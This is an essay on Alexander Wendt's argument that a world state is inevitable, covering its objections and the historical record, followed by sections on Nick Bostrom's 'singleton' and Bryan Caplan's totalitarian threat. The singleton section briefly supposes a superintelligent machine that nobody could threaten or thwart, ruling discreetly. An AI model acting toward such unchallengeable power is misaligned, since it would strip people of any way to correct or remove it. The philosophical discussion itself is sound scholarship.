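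Deudney did not adopt Wendt's view that a world state is inevitable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has more recently called the top-down world state impractical and conceptually dead.

### The struggle for recognition

Wendt found the missing explanation in the work of the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who thought that people struggle for recognition. To recognize someone is to accept limits on how you may treat them and to owe them reasons if you exceed those limits. People do not recognize a slave, or an enemy in a lawless world, and may kill either as they see fit. Safety is therefore one reason to want recognition, but Wendt thinks there is a deeper one. He argues that being a self at all depends on other people, just as being a teacher depends on having students. He considers the desire for recognition as basic as the desire for physical security, since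 it is hard to explain why anyone fights in a war or joins a revolution if survival always comes first.

Wendt distinguishes thin recognition, which is equal legal standing, from thick recognition, which is respect for what makes a person or group special, such as being a great power or God's chosen people. Demands for thick recognition never end, but a world state would not have to satisfy them. It would only need the people making those demands to obey the law and refrain from violence.

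Wendt argues that when two parties recognize each other, they also begin to form a group. For example, the rulers of Europe acknowledged one another's sovereignty at the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. Each state gained rights of its own, but together they also became a society with rules, which they were willing to defend against outsiders such as the Ottoman Empire. They may have done this for selfish reasons, but each state's new rights existed only because the others respected them. Wendt expects states that come to appreciate this to develop some loyalty to the group.

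One-sided recognition is less stable. The stronger party might like to receive respect without giving any, but holding down people who want to be treated as equals takes a lot of effort and resources. Hegel added that the master gets little from the slave's recognition, because recognition has value only when it comes from someone whose opinion counts, and the master has already decided that the slave's does not.

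One objection is that slavery, serfdom and empire each lasted for centuries. Wendt replies that people may obey because they are afraid, because they cannot organize a revolt, or because others have taught them that they deserve no better. In the last case, he thinks they still have an objective interest in recognition even though they feel no need for it. But if revolt is evidence of the desire for recognition and obedience only means that the desire is dormant, almost nothing people do could count against the theory. Wendt would point out that unequal orders have tended to collapse in the long run, but so have most political orders of every kind.

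People also need recognition from outside their own country. A government can decide that the people of another country are enemies and kill them for belonging to the wrong group, whatever they have done as individuals. So as long as war is possible, even someone with full rights at home lacks secure recognition. Groups want recognition too, and Wendt does not expect nations to join a larger political body unless it acknowledges their differences.

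Hegel believed that the struggle between individuals ends in a state, but that the struggle between states continues and sometimes leads to war. Wendt thinks Hegel stopped there because he did not foresee how destructive war would become. Wendt connects the arms competition to the desire for recognition by arguing that a state that can no longer protect itself alone has a reason to identify with others.

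### Four kinds of anarchy and why each one fails

Wendt divides the development of a world state into five stages. Each stage is a problem that states have to solve, and the stages are arranged roughly from easiest to hardest. He does not insist that they happen in order, and states may skip some or slip back.

In a system of states, nobody recognizes anybody else. States regard each other as enemies and accept no limits on what they may do. If one of two rivals is much stronger, it conquers the other, and a run of such conquests could in principle unite the world. But an empire that does not recognize the people it has conquered will face revolts until it breaks up. If it recognizes them as full subjects, it becomes a stable world state more directly. If the two rivals are equally strong, each has to spend heavily on preparing for war, and better weapons make this increasingly expensive.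 Eventually both are exhausted and agree to recognize each other, which frees their resources for other purposes. Wendt interprets the Peace of Westphalia as an agreement of this kind.

The result is a society of states, in which governments respect one another's sovereignty and no longer try to abolish each other. They are now rivals instead of enemies, but they may still fight limited wars over territory or other gains. These wars grow more expensive as weapons improve, and people have less reason to die in them when their country would survive a defeat. Wendt therefore expects people to press their leaders to stop using war as a tool of policy. He suspects that this could happen without democracy, as long as leaders somehow feel the pressure.

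The Second World War shows that a society of states can fall back into conquest. Wendt thinks a world state would still have emerged eventually if the Axis had won, because the conquered peoples would have rebelled and restored the old system, or the victors would have ended up recognizing them. This may be right as a matter of logic, but people living through such a setback would find little comfort in the theory.

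Once states give up war among themselves, they form what Wendt calls a world society, in which they recognize foreign individuals as well as foreign governments. But they have no protection against a member that returns to war. If a revolution brought an aggressive government to power in one country, nothing would oblige the other members to help its victims.

Wendt explains the next move with three states, A, B and C. A and B share a peaceful border and enjoy the savings it brings. Then C threatens to conquer B. If C succeeds, A will have a hostile power on a border that used to be safe, so A has a reason to defend B even though nobody has threatened A. States that see this will survive more often than states that do not, and over time will make up more of the system. This explains well why neighbours form lasting alliances, but it works less well for the whole world, because Norway would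 not lose a safe border if another state conquered Paraguay.

In the fourth stage, universal collective security, every state has promised to defend every other. Wendt sees early versions of this in NATO's survival after the Cold War and in the coalition that fought the first Gulf War. Kant's federation goes about this far, and most modern liberals go no further. States at this stage have peace, recognition and some means of enforcing both while keeping their sovereignty, so it is not obvious why they would give it up.

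### The last step and the great powers

Realists usually object to collective security because they expect states to leave the fighting to others, so that the system fails when someone needs it. Wendt thinks this objection has some force, but that such a failure would return states to ordinary anarchy instead of moving them to a world state. He also thinks realists underestimate the loyalty that states would have developed by then. He relies instead on two other weaknesses of collective security. A member could lawfully leave and arm itself for an attack, and every member would still have the right to decide on its own that certain foreigners no longer count and may be killed. A member might never use this right, but the others would remain exposed to a change of policy.

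Wendt gives several reasons why states would respond to these weaknesses by moving closer to a world state. One is the memory of disaster. The two world wars helped bring about European integration, and he suggests that a shared disaster, perhaps a regional nuclear war, could do the same for the world. Deudney once had a similar hope but later lost confidence in it.

Another reason is embarrassment. If states already defend each other whenever they need to, they lose nothing by making the duty binding unless they want to keep the option of backing out. Governments that think of themselves as civilized and law-abiding would find it hard to say openly that they want this option. But they have a better excuse, since a government may fully intend to keep its promise and still share Stalin's worry about who would run the agency that enforces it.

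Wendt's most important reason is that recognition which depends on someone's goodwill is a kind of charity. People want it as a right, and a right needs an authority that can enforce it. This explains why individuals and small states, which are at the mercy of the strong and have little to lose, would favour a world state. In his theory, they do the most to drive the process. The argument does not explain why the great powers would agree. Wendt calls them "arguably the greatest hurdle", because they can protect themselves, use their control of immigration to preserve their wealth, and treat other states more or less as they please.

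Wendt answers that the great powers' position will get worse. As destructive weapons spread, small states and groups that feel humiliated will be able to do more harm to the powerful. His examples are North Korea and al-Qaeda. Small and middle-sized states may also unite into new great powers and start new arms races. In the end, a great power will have to choose between a world of growing threats and a world in which others have what they want, and Wendt thinks the second is clearly the rational choice.

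That choice is less clear than he makes it sound. A great power threatened by small enemies can also try to keep weapons out of their hands, deter them or make concessions to a few of them, and all of these are smaller sacrifices than giving up sovereignty. Kavka's points apply here too. Deterrence works on a small nuclear state at least as well as on a large one, and each great power would still prefer that its rivals submit to the new authority first. Al-Qaeda is harder to deter, but equal legal standing in a secular world state seems unlikely to have satisfied it. Wendt's reasons also conflict with each other, because the argument from embarrassment applies only to great powers that are already loyal to everyone else, while the argument from rising threats is meant for great powers that are not.

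### Despotism, nationalism and the missing outsider

Even if states create a world state, it may not last, and the world might alternate between unity and anarchy forever. Wendt accepts that an outside shock could destroy a world state, so he needs to show only that nothing inside it would necessarily bring it down.

Kant feared that a world government would become a despotism. Wendt grants that one could, if it had a legitimate monopoly of force and nothing more. But he argues that a state that denied some of its subjects equal recognition would provoke the same struggle that brought down earlier empires, so it would not be the end of the process. He considers despotism unlikely in a world state founded on equal recognition, where the greater danger is that each voter would have very little influence. Large democracies already have this problem and reduce it with representatives and local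 self-government. He adds that people also accept governments for protecting equal rights and delivering prosperity.

Wendt's sharpest reply is that anarchy is itself despotic, because a sovereign state can use violence against foreigners who have no vote and no court to appeal to. He asked to whom the United States was accountable for the civilians it had killed in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. This does not answer Craig's point that the victims of a worldwide tyranny would have no foreign power to turn to. The long-run instability of a despotic world state would not help them much either, since by Wendt's own account unequal orders have lasted for a very long time even with rivals on their borders.

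Wendt treats nationalism as evidence in his favour, even though it greatly increased the number of states when the European empires ended. In 1945 most people lived in empires that did not recognize them as full subjects. They fought for recognition and won it, and can now join larger institutions by consent. He expects more states to break up and thinks this is necessary because people will not accept a larger identity until others have recognized their own. His view has some support, since several countries that left the Soviet bloc soon asked to join the European Union. But if mergers and break-ups both count as progress toward unity, it is difficult to say what pattern of state formation would show that Wendt was wrong.

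The last problem comes from Wendt's own premise that every self needs an "Other" to recognize it, since a world state would have nobody outside it. He answers that the state and its citizens would recognize each other, as they do within countries today. The world state could also define itself against the anarchy of earlier centuries, as modern Germany partly defines itself against the Nazi state. Wendt concedes that the past cannot literally recognize anyone. The German example may also be weaker than it looks, because Germany has neighbours who remember the Nazi state and would object if Germans forgot it.

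In a note, Wendt mentions conflict over the distribution of wealth as another possible source of instability. He thinks such conflict could delay a world state but is no reason to keep territorial sovereignty forever, and he admits that the subject deserves much more attention. It probably does, since a single authority over rich and poor countries would give the poor an obvious target for their demands.

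Politics would continue in Wendt's world state, including struggles over poverty, pollution and status. War would end because he would classify organized violence against the world state as crime, though a large rebellion would be just as deadly under that name.

### The moral argument

In 2003 Wendt thought that a world state would be a good thing, but he treated this as a separate matter from whether one would form. Wendt (2015), in *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, instead argued that the moral case helps explain why a world state will form, because it leads states to take the last step. The text is the transcript of a talk he gave at Hiram College in Ohio, which Baylor University's *Timothy Burns Debates Alexander Wendt on the Desirability of a World State* dates to 28 February 2014.

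The world state in the talk is minimal. It controls organized violence and leaves taxation, education, culture and nearly everything else to existing countries. These countries also keep their own armed forces, but they lose the right to use them abroad on their own authority. Wendt borrows the German jurist Carl Schmitt's idea that the sovereign is whoever decides what to do when the rules give no clear answer. In matters of security, this means deciding who is an enemy and may be killed. About 190 governments now have this power, and Wendt would transfer it to the world as a whole, perhaps through a stronger United Nations.

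Wendt asks his audience to imagine that liberal democracy has spread everywhere and that countries no longer want to fight. He thinks this world, which many thinkers would regard as the final stage, would still be unstable, because its citizens would believe in principles that their countries' sovereignty violates.

Liberals hold that all human beings have the same basic rights, regardless of the circumstances of their birth. Wendt infers that people should be able to move between countries as freely as they do within them. Immigration controls give a child born in Bangladesh far worse chances than one born in the United States, and they help keep rich countries rich by shutting out workers who would bring wages down. Liberals also believe in a right not to be killed arbitrarily. If the American government sent the army into a gang-ridden part of Cleveland and killed hundreds of bystanders,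 the people in charge would face serious consequences, but when the United States killed thousands of innocent Iraqis, their families had no redress.

The democratic argument begins from the principle that power should be accountable to the people it affects. American decisions affect Canadians all the time, and the invasion of Iraq affected Iraqis, but neither had a vote. One could reply that Americans are a free association and may govern themselves as they like. Wendt answers with what theorists of democracy call the boundary problem. A people must settle who belongs to it before it can vote on anything, and it cannot settle that by a vote without first deciding who may take part. In practice, membership has depended on language, ethnicity and historical accident, none of which is a democratic justification. Wendt concludes that everyone on Earth should have a say in how to divide the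 world, after which groups could still choose to separate.

Much of this argument supports a far more powerful world state than the one he proposes. An authority that controls only violence would leave immigration to its members, so Bangladeshis would be no freer to move than before. It would also do nothing for Canadians affected by American economic policy. Only the argument about killing supports his minimal design. A more powerful state would be harder to create and would give people more reason to fear despotism.

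Wendt answers that fear by predicting that a world state would grow slowly and by consent, as the European Union did, with countries insisting on checks and balances as a condition of joining. India shows that a democracy can include more than a billion people who speak hundreds of languages. Burns (2015), Wendt's opponent at Hiram, replied in *What’s Wrong With a World State* that Kant's deepest concern was a people's loss of self-rule, and that modern technology makes this danger worse.

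In the talk, Wendt also gives a different reason for the United States to join. He concedes that nobody could force it to, and relies instead on Hegel's argument that a master gains little from respect obtained by threats. Americans who want others to respect them freely would have to make themselves accountable to others, and he expects them eventually to choose their liberal and democratic principles over their national independence. But countries can live with a contradiction between their principles and their institutions for a long time, as the United States did with slavery before the Civil War ended it.

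The danger from weapons matters much less in this version. Wendt says in the talk that economic ties and nuclear arsenals have already made major war between states of similar strength almost impossible. If so, a world state is no longer needed to prevent such a war, and the case for it rests on justice for the people whom powerful states can still kill with impunity. If he is too optimistic about nuclear deterrence, the older argument from catastrophe still applies, but so does Kavka's question about who would disarm first.

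## Objections to Wendt and the record since 2003

Wendt's claim that a world state will form whatever people intend fits poorly with his earlier work. He was a founder of constructivism, a school of international relations that traces what states want to shared ideas and habits, which people can change. In a 1992 article, he argued that anarchy is what states make of it. If so, it is not obvious why states could not maintain anarchy forever.

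### Whether inevitability leaves room for choice

Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, wrote that very little apart from death lies beyond human free will, and that Wendt wanted to put the world state beyond it too. Shannon accepted that a world state could form, but objected that Wendt both relies on human choice and neglects it. In Wendt's theory, people who want recognition rebel, bargain and form alliances, and these actions move the world from one stage to the next, but the result is a world state whatever they decide. Shannon also objected on practical grounds that calling a world state inevitable draws attention away from the conditions that would make it possible.

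Free choice and a predictable result can coexist. Supermarket shoppers each choose their own queue, and the queues end up about the same length. But this works because there are many shoppers, and anyone who picks a slow queue can move. A handful of governments control nearly all the world's nuclear weapons, and some of their mistakes would be permanent. Shannon therefore found a gap in Wendt's argument rather than a contradiction, since Wendt has to explain why no great power could refuse indefinitely to join a world state.

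Wendt had already offered a partial defence in 2003. He argued that people choose among many routes to the world state and are responsible for what happens along the way. He also argued that states that give up the freedom to make war can do things together that none of them could do under anarchy. He admitted that believing in an inevitable future is risky, because people could use it to justify "forcing history along", even by war against those who disagree. He thought that some of the worst crimes of Nazism and Bolshevism came from this kind of faith.

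The exchange between Shannon and Wendt (2005) appeared in a single issue of the *European Journal of International Relations*. Wendt replied that teleological thinking makes people aware of how their everyday actions help or hinder the final outcome, and that it gives them hope that a world state will one day exist and the belief that communities, like individuals, can decide their own fate.

These may be good reasons to want the theory to be true, but they are not evidence that it is. The last one supports Shannon's objection, because a community that can decide its own fate can decide against a world state. The practical effect of believing that a world state is inevitable is harder to settle. Some Marxists who thought socialism was inevitable worked hard to bring it about, and others waited.

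### Path dependence and other places to stop

An institution is path-dependent when each step it takes makes it harder to abandon. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard. Typewriter makers adopted the layout because it slowed typists down and kept the keys from jamming, and people still use it because so many have learned it. Wendt had used research on this kind of feedback to support his theory. In *The Paradox of Path Dependence*, published by E-International Relations, Dillon Stone Tatum objected that path dependence can explain afterwards why an institution lasted, but nobody can use it to predict where the institution will end up, because a random event may push it onto another path.

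This objection does not defeat Wendt's argument, because he had already granted that an outside shock could stop the process. An unpredictable route can also have a predictable end. Someone who wanders at random through a building with one exit and no way back in will eventually end up outside.

The keyboard example damages Wendt's argument more than random events do, because it suggests that the process he describes could end in several different ways. With a slightly different history, typists might have learned another layout and found it just as hard to give up. Sovereignty could be hard to give up for the same reason. Every government has built its army, border controls and diplomacy around it, so the first to abandon it would lose the most.

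In *Panarchy Is What We Make Of It*, Hartzog argued that the world is heading instead for a global governance network, in which many bodies adapt to one another without a single authority at the top, and that this would be stable. Wendt had considered similar arrangements in 2003, including a "neo-medieval" order of overlapping authorities, but thought they could only be transitional because a great power could still use violence without permission.

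It is hard to see how a network would stop a nuclear power that ignored it. That makes the network unsafe or unjust, but Wendt's argument requires it to be unstable. By 2014 he thought that war between major powers had become almost impossible. If he was right, a loose network backed by nuclear deterrence might last for a very long time, because no shock would be strong enough to change it.

A little arithmetic shows how much Wendt's conclusion depends on there being no other exit. Suppose that in each century there is a chance p that a permanent world state forms, a chance q that a catastrophe ends organized politics, and a chance s that the world settles permanently into some other arrangement. If these chances stay constant, the chance that the world state comes first is

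p / (p + q + s).

If p is 10 per cent and q and s are 5 per cent each, the probability of a world state is one half. A world state is certain only if q and s are both zero. Wendt argues at length that s is zero, but the arms competition in his own theory is a reason to think that q is not.

### What could count against the theory

Wendt's argument allows for any number of reversals. He claims only that a step backwards "will eventually be balanced by two steps forward", and he sets no deadline, so no finite record can refute the claim. If states broke up and fought for the next three centuries, he could still say that the forward steps were coming.

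The parts of Wendt's theory are easier to test than the whole. Historians could compare political orders of similar wealth and military strength to see whether those that treat their subjects as equals last longer. If they do not, the struggle for recognition does not destabilize unequal orders as Wendt claims. Political scientists could check whether states give up more control over their armed forces as weapons become more destructive. The early evidence is unfavourable to Wendt, because no nuclear-armed state has given a common authority the final say over its weapons. Britain kept the final say over its own while it belonged to the European Union, and France, which is still a member, does the same.

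Wendt counts newly independent states as support for his theory because he thinks nations need recognition before they will join something larger. This would be more convincing if nations that had gained recognition then gave up control over the use of force. Many have joined alliances, courts and trade bodies, but none that became independent after 1945 has given a common institution the final say over its army.

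In the Hiram talk, Wendt pointed to three signs that the world is moving toward a single state: the falling number of independent political units, European integration, and the growing use of UN authorization for war. He did not think these signs proved that a world state was inevitable, but they can be checked against the record.

### From 600,000 polities to fewer than 200

Wendt told his audience that the world had about 600,000 independent political units 5,000 years ago and has fewer than 200 today. The estimate comes from a 1978 article by Robert Carneiro, an anthropologist at the American Museum of Natural History. Wendt's 2003 article dates the same number to 1000 BC, some 2,000 years later. In *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, a lecture published in 2005, Carneiro put the number at roughly half a million around 1500 BC, which he thought was the highest it had ever been.

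Nobody counted these units at the time. Most of them were self-governing villages. Carneiro had lived with one such group, the Kuikuru of central Brazil, whose village had about 145 people. At that size, 600,000 villages would have held 87 million people. Modern estimates of the world's population in 1000 BC range from about 50 million to a little over 100 million, and millions of those people already lived in large states. So the average unit was probably smaller than the Kuikuru village, or there were fewer than 600,000 units. Even a fivefold error would not erase the decline in the number of units.

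The cause of the decline is the more serious problem. Carneiro attributes it to war in places that people could not leave. In the Amazon forest, a defeated village could move and plant its crops elsewhere. In the river valleys of coastal Peru, which have desert on both sides, the losers had to stay and submit. Victorious villages became chiefdoms, and strong chiefdoms absorbed weaker ones until some grew into states. Carneiro found the same pattern along the Nile and in the Valley of Mexico.

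Carneiro also described how chiefs held these conquests together. The chiefdom of Coosa, in what is now Georgia, left defeated chiefs in office, and one of them stopped paying tribute and broke away. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia when the English arrived, replaced defeated chiefs with his own brothers and sons. Coosa's trouble fits Wendt's view that conquered people rebel. But Powhatan's solution relied on loyal relatives and had little to do with recognizing conquered people as equals.

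Wendt acknowledges in a note that much of the historical consolidation came through conquest. He also thinks that mutual recognition has made conquest illegitimate and that nobody is strong enough to conquer the world. These views weaken his evidence, because he expects an end to the process that reduced 600,000 units to a few hundred. Recognition may even keep the number high, since it protects small states that a stronger neighbour would once have absorbed.

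The number of states has risen since 1945. The United Nations began with 51 members, which did not include every independent country, and now has 193. Montenegro and South Sudan have joined since 2003. No two members have merged since 1990, when the two Germanies and the two Yemens did. In the talk, Wendt challenged sceptics to explain why consolidation would ever stop, "perhaps when two states are left", but for the last eighty years it has stopped at a much higher number.

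Carneiro thought the trend would clearly end in the political unification of the world. But the long-run figures do not support Wendt's guess of 100 to 200 years. A fall from 600,000 in 1000 BC to 200 today means the number has halved about every 260 years on average. At that rate it would reach one around AD 4000. Using Carneiro's later figures, it would do so around 4350, and using the starting date Wendt gave in the talk, around 5300. To fall from 200 to one within 200 years, the number would have to halve every 26 years.

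Archaeologists have reached a similar date by another method. In *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004) coded all 289 archaeological traditions in a standard catalogue. They found that political integration had risen along a quadratic curve for 12,000 years, and concluded that a world state would probably appear by AD 5000. They acknowledged possible problems with the method. One is that any curve that keeps rising will eventually reach the level that represents a world state, so the result depends mostly on which curve is chosen.

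The path toward larger polities has also been less smooth than such curves suggest. According to *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy*, every system of polities has gone through cycles in which one polity becomes large and powerful and then declines, and occasionally one grows larger than any before it. This pattern is compatible with a world state forming, but also with that state later breaking up. Turchin (2005) described the same long trend in a research proposal and wrote that it would "probably eventually" produce a single world state. The evidence supports Turchin's "probably eventually" better than Wendt's "inevitable".

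### European integration after Brexit

The European Union is a better precedent for Wendt than ancient conquests, because its members joined by choice. In his talk, he said he expected it to consolidate further soon, even on security. Two years later Britain voted to leave, which it did in 2020.

Brexit fits poorly with Wendt's account of nationalism. A former colony that insists on independence may be seeking recognition that it never had, but Britain had been a recognized great power for centuries, and a majority of its voters still wanted to take authority back from a larger body. One departure is weak evidence, and the other 27 members have stayed. Still, Brexit shows that recognition can leave a nation either more or less willing to pool its sovereignty.

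Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 pushed the remaining members closer together. The Union began helping to pay for weapons sent to Ukraine, and in 2025 it agreed to lend its members up to 150 billion euros for defence. Each government still decides whether its own soldiers will fight. This fits Wendt's explanation of why neighbours defend each other against a common threat, but it is weaker evidence for a world state. A union that grows closer out of fear of Russia might become one of several armed blocs, and the world has no outside enemy to fear.

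### War and the Security Council

Wendt told his audience in Ohio that it was now "completely illegitimate to try to conquer other states". On 27 February 2014, the day before he spoke, Russian soldiers without insignia seized the parliament building in Crimea. Russia annexed the peninsula within three weeks, and claimed four more Ukrainian regions in 2022. In the General Assembly, 143 states condemned the second annexation. Most governments therefore still accept the rule Wendt described, but their votes did not return the territory.

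Civil wars have become more common too. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research project, counted 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, about twice as many as in 2003 and the most since its records begin in 1946. Wendt's theory is mainly about war between states, and he had said that peace was incomplete in much of the world. But he defines a state by its monopoly on legitimate violence, and many governments are struggling to maintain that monopoly within their borders.

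His last sign was that great powers increasingly ask the UN Security Council to approve their wars. He cited the Gulf War, Bosnia and Libya, and called the practice an "embryo" of collective authority over violence. He acknowledged that Kosovo and Iraq did not fit this pattern.

The Security Council's 2011 authorization of force to protect civilians in Libya now looks more like a high point than the start of a trend. The NATO campaign ended with the overthrow of the government, and Russia and China complained that NATO had gone beyond its mandate. Over the next decade Russia vetoed more than a dozen resolutions on Syria, often together with China. In February 2022 it vetoed a resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 without the Council's authorization.

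The Security Council has continued to authorize force when no permanent member strongly objects, as it did for Mali in 2012 and Haiti in 2023. These cases reveal little about its authority over great powers, because a government that seeks approval only when it expects to get it has given up none of its freedom to act. Cases in which a great power wants to fight but cannot get approval are more informative, and in Kosovo, Iraq and Ukraine, great powers fought anyway. Wendt had named unauthorized violence by great powers as the key problem for any arrangement short of a world state.

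The work of the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott suggests another objection to Wendt. Oakeshott distinguished between an enterprise association, whose members join to pursue a common purpose, and a civil association, whose members share only a set of rules. A fire brigade is an enterprise association, while drivers on a public road are more like a civil association, since they obey the same traffic laws on their way to different places.

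This distinction challenges Wendt's last step. He thinks a state must be able to act as a single agent, so its members must see themselves as a "we". But if states can live under common rules as drivers do, they may not need to become one body with one will. Even Russia showed some sign of accepting common rules when it invaded Ukraine. It appealed to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which it would have had no reason to do if it thought the rules did not apply to it.

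But drivers also have police and courts, and Oakeshott expected a civil association to have offices that judge disputes and enforce the rules. The Council cannot fill that role against any of its five permanent members, because each can veto a resolution against itself.

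## Bostrom's singleton and the danger of permanent tyranny, 2002 to 2025

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, considered what would follow if an agency of any form had power over everyone, which the Security Council does not. He called this arrangement a "singleton" in informal remarks in 2002 and explained it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005).

### A single agency at the top

Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

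A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. A superintelligent machine, meaning one far more capable than any human, would be a singleton if nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom thinks such a machine might enforce a few basic rules so discreetly that people hardly noticed it. He also counts a moral code as a singleton, though it is not an organization, if everyone follows it and it is detailed enough to coordinate what the whole world does. Such a code could spread if it told its followers to favour one another and they could reliably tell who else followed it. Once enough people had adopted it, the rest would do better by joining them.

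Wendt's world state has to be legitimate, so someone who ruled the world by terror alone would head a singleton but not a world state. In other respects Bostrom's definition is stricter. Members of Wendt's minimal world state would set their own taxes and keep their own armies, so the world state might not be able to put down a large rebellion. A government of the whole Earth would also not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

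A singleton is appealing because it can prevent every threat, including threats to itself, and can therefore enforce any agreement. The same power makes it dangerous, because nobody can remove it.

### What a singleton could solve

Bostrom lists four problems that may be unsolvable as long as many independent agencies share the highest level of decision-making. The most familiar is the arms race, which is expensive even if it never leads to war. Bostrom was thinking partly of future weapons based on nanotechnology, the construction of machines from individual atoms and molecules.

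Another problem is a race to colonize space. The American economist Robin Hanson had built a model in which competing colonists use up unowned resources, as rival fishing fleets deplete the open sea. Bostrom also worried that one state or small group might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. The winner might then become a singleton itself, but Bostrom thought a singleton created in advance could share the benefits more fairly.

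The last problem is evolution. Competition favours whatever survives and reproduces best, which may not be anything people value. Over a long enough time, it could produce a world we would consider dreadful, even if nobody chose it. A singleton could change the conditions so that other traits succeeded.

A few states could end an arms race with a treaty and good inspections, as Deudney proposes. It is harder to see how a treaty could control evolution or the settlement of space, because a single group that left could eventually outnumber everyone who stayed. These problems also have no end date, so a singleton that lasted a century would only postpone them. The strongest reasons for having a singleton are therefore also reasons for making it permanent.

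### What the world would lose

Bostrom concedes that a singleton might add layers of bureaucracy and that trying to create one by force could be dangerous. His main worry is that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". Like Craig, he points out that there would be no other states to invade it or to take in people who left. He adds that in a world with several states, the others can overtake a failing one economically, supply it with new technology and show its people that a better society is possible.

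A bad singleton would have no rival states to invade it, take in its people, or broadcast to them, and past tyrannies have faced all three pressures. The Khmer Rouge, for example, killed roughly a quarter of Cambodia's people in less than four years, and lost power because Vietnam invaded. East Germany lost about three million people to the West before it built the Berlin Wall, and many of those who remained watched West German television.

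The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* defends free trade and nearly open borders. Its central objection to a global state is that people could no longer "vote with their feet" by moving to a better-governed country. But most people cannot do this now, since rich countries keep them out, and a world government that opened its internal borders would make it easier to leave a badly run region. Nobody could leave the world government itself, however, so the objection is strongest against one that controls much of everyday life.

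### Whether a singleton is likely

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, a claim he calls the singleton hypothesis. His historical evidence is that people have organized themselves on larger and larger scales, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states, and now regional alliances and international institutions.

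This evidence has the same weakness here as in Wendt's argument, because most of the early mergers happened by conquest. The latest items on Bostrom's list also differ from the earlier ones, since the United Nations can rarely give orders to a great power the way a nation state can to its cities. No political unit has had the power to prevent every threat to itself, and even Rome and the Soviet Union, which covered vast territories, fell. The trend toward larger units is therefore weak evidence that anyone will build one that cannot fall.

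Bostrom describes other ways a singleton could arise besides the trend. An agency with a decisive lead in artificial intelligence or nanotechnology could stop others from catching up. Support for a singleton could also grow gradually as problems that need worldwide coordination became more obvious, or quickly after a disaster, as the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. Better surveillance and reliable lie detectors would make central control easier, while encryption would make it harder.

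The hypothesis is easier to believe than Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable, because Bostrom says only that a singleton is likely, and a singleton can take many forms. But he sets no deadline either. Interstellar distances may also weaken the hypothesis. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so if no singleton had formed before people settled other stars, creating one afterwards would be very hard unless the settlers all came to share the same values.

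### Why totalitarian regimes have ended

Bostrom suggested that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if it could use surveillance and mind control to stop every internal challenge. The American economist Bryan Caplan wrote about the worst version of that outcome in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008).

Caplan distinguishes totalitarian governments from ordinary dictatorships, which have often lasted a long time. A totalitarian government tries to remake human nature. Since most people do not want to be remade, it has to threaten them with terrible punishments and carry them out often enough to be believed. By Caplan's count, such governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last long. He asks whether totalitarianism is inherently short-lived or the world was lucky.

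Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years, but only because it lost a war. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and Caplan thinks he could have ruled for life if he had listened to his generals, who wanted a more cautious foreign policy. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, even while millions of their people starved. Caplan concludes that bad performance did not bring these systems down. They changed when conditions were comparatively good, because new leaders were no longer willing to accept the sacrifices needed to continue them.

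Caplan therefore regards succession as the weak point. Khrushchev freed most of Stalin's slave labourers and admitted some of Stalin's crimes, which demoralized loyal Communists. The leaders who replaced him stopped the criticism of Stalin, but they grew old, and it became hard to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years. In 1985 they chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54, and his moderate reforms got out of control. In China, within a few years of Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping reversed much of Mao's programme.

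These leaders lost faith partly because they could compare their own countries with others. Top officials were the most likely to travel abroad or read foreign reports, and it was obvious to them that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime can protect its future leaders from such comparisons by shutting itself off, as Albania and North Korea did. But then it cannot borrow foreign ideas, and it may fall so far behind that its neighbours can overthrow it at little risk. Caplan calls this a dilemma, and a totalitarian world government would not face it. Its officials would have no better country to visit, and it could stagnate for centuries without losing a war.

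Caplan admits that he has very few cases, and that the whole Soviet bloc counts as only one. His argument also overlooks people's ability to compare the present with the past, which a world government could not prevent by closing a border. If that government began as a democracy, as he expects, people would remember or read about a better life before the tyranny. The rulers would have to falsify history and keep it false, as the Party does in George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. That is possible, but it would take at least a generation, and until then the regime would be less secure than he suggests.

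### Technologies that could make tyranny last

Caplan argues that surveillance is not the technology that matters most, because totalitarian governments already controlled the public well enough without it. The later Soviet Union kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He thinks the real danger to such a regime is a secret sceptic who rises through the party, as Gorbachev did, and that cameras in people's homes would do little to expose one.

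Other inventions might help a regime stay in power. It could scan the brains of candidates for high office, give people drugs that made them docile, or use genetic tests to keep independent-minded people out of the party. In time it might breed citizens who would never want to rebel. It could also avoid succession problems by keeping its leader alive. Caplan thinks that Stalin and Mao might still have been in power in 2008 if doctors could have kept them in good health indefinitely.

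Orwell's critics reply that he was wrong about technology, since photocopiers and fax machines helped people behind the Iron Curtain organize and learn about the outside world. Caplan accepts this about the past but does not think we can infer much from it about brain scans or genetic engineering. He thinks these inventions would do a great deal of good, so he would leave them to individuals and watch governments closely rather than ban them.

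### Caplan's objection to world government

Caplan thought the most dangerous political change would be a move toward world government. He did not expect one soon, because nationalism stood in the way. But he thought the European Union might inspire similar unions elsewhere, and these might merge over several centuries. In his view, a powerful world environmental agency could also lead to world government, because anyone who controlled environmental policy would control much of the economy.

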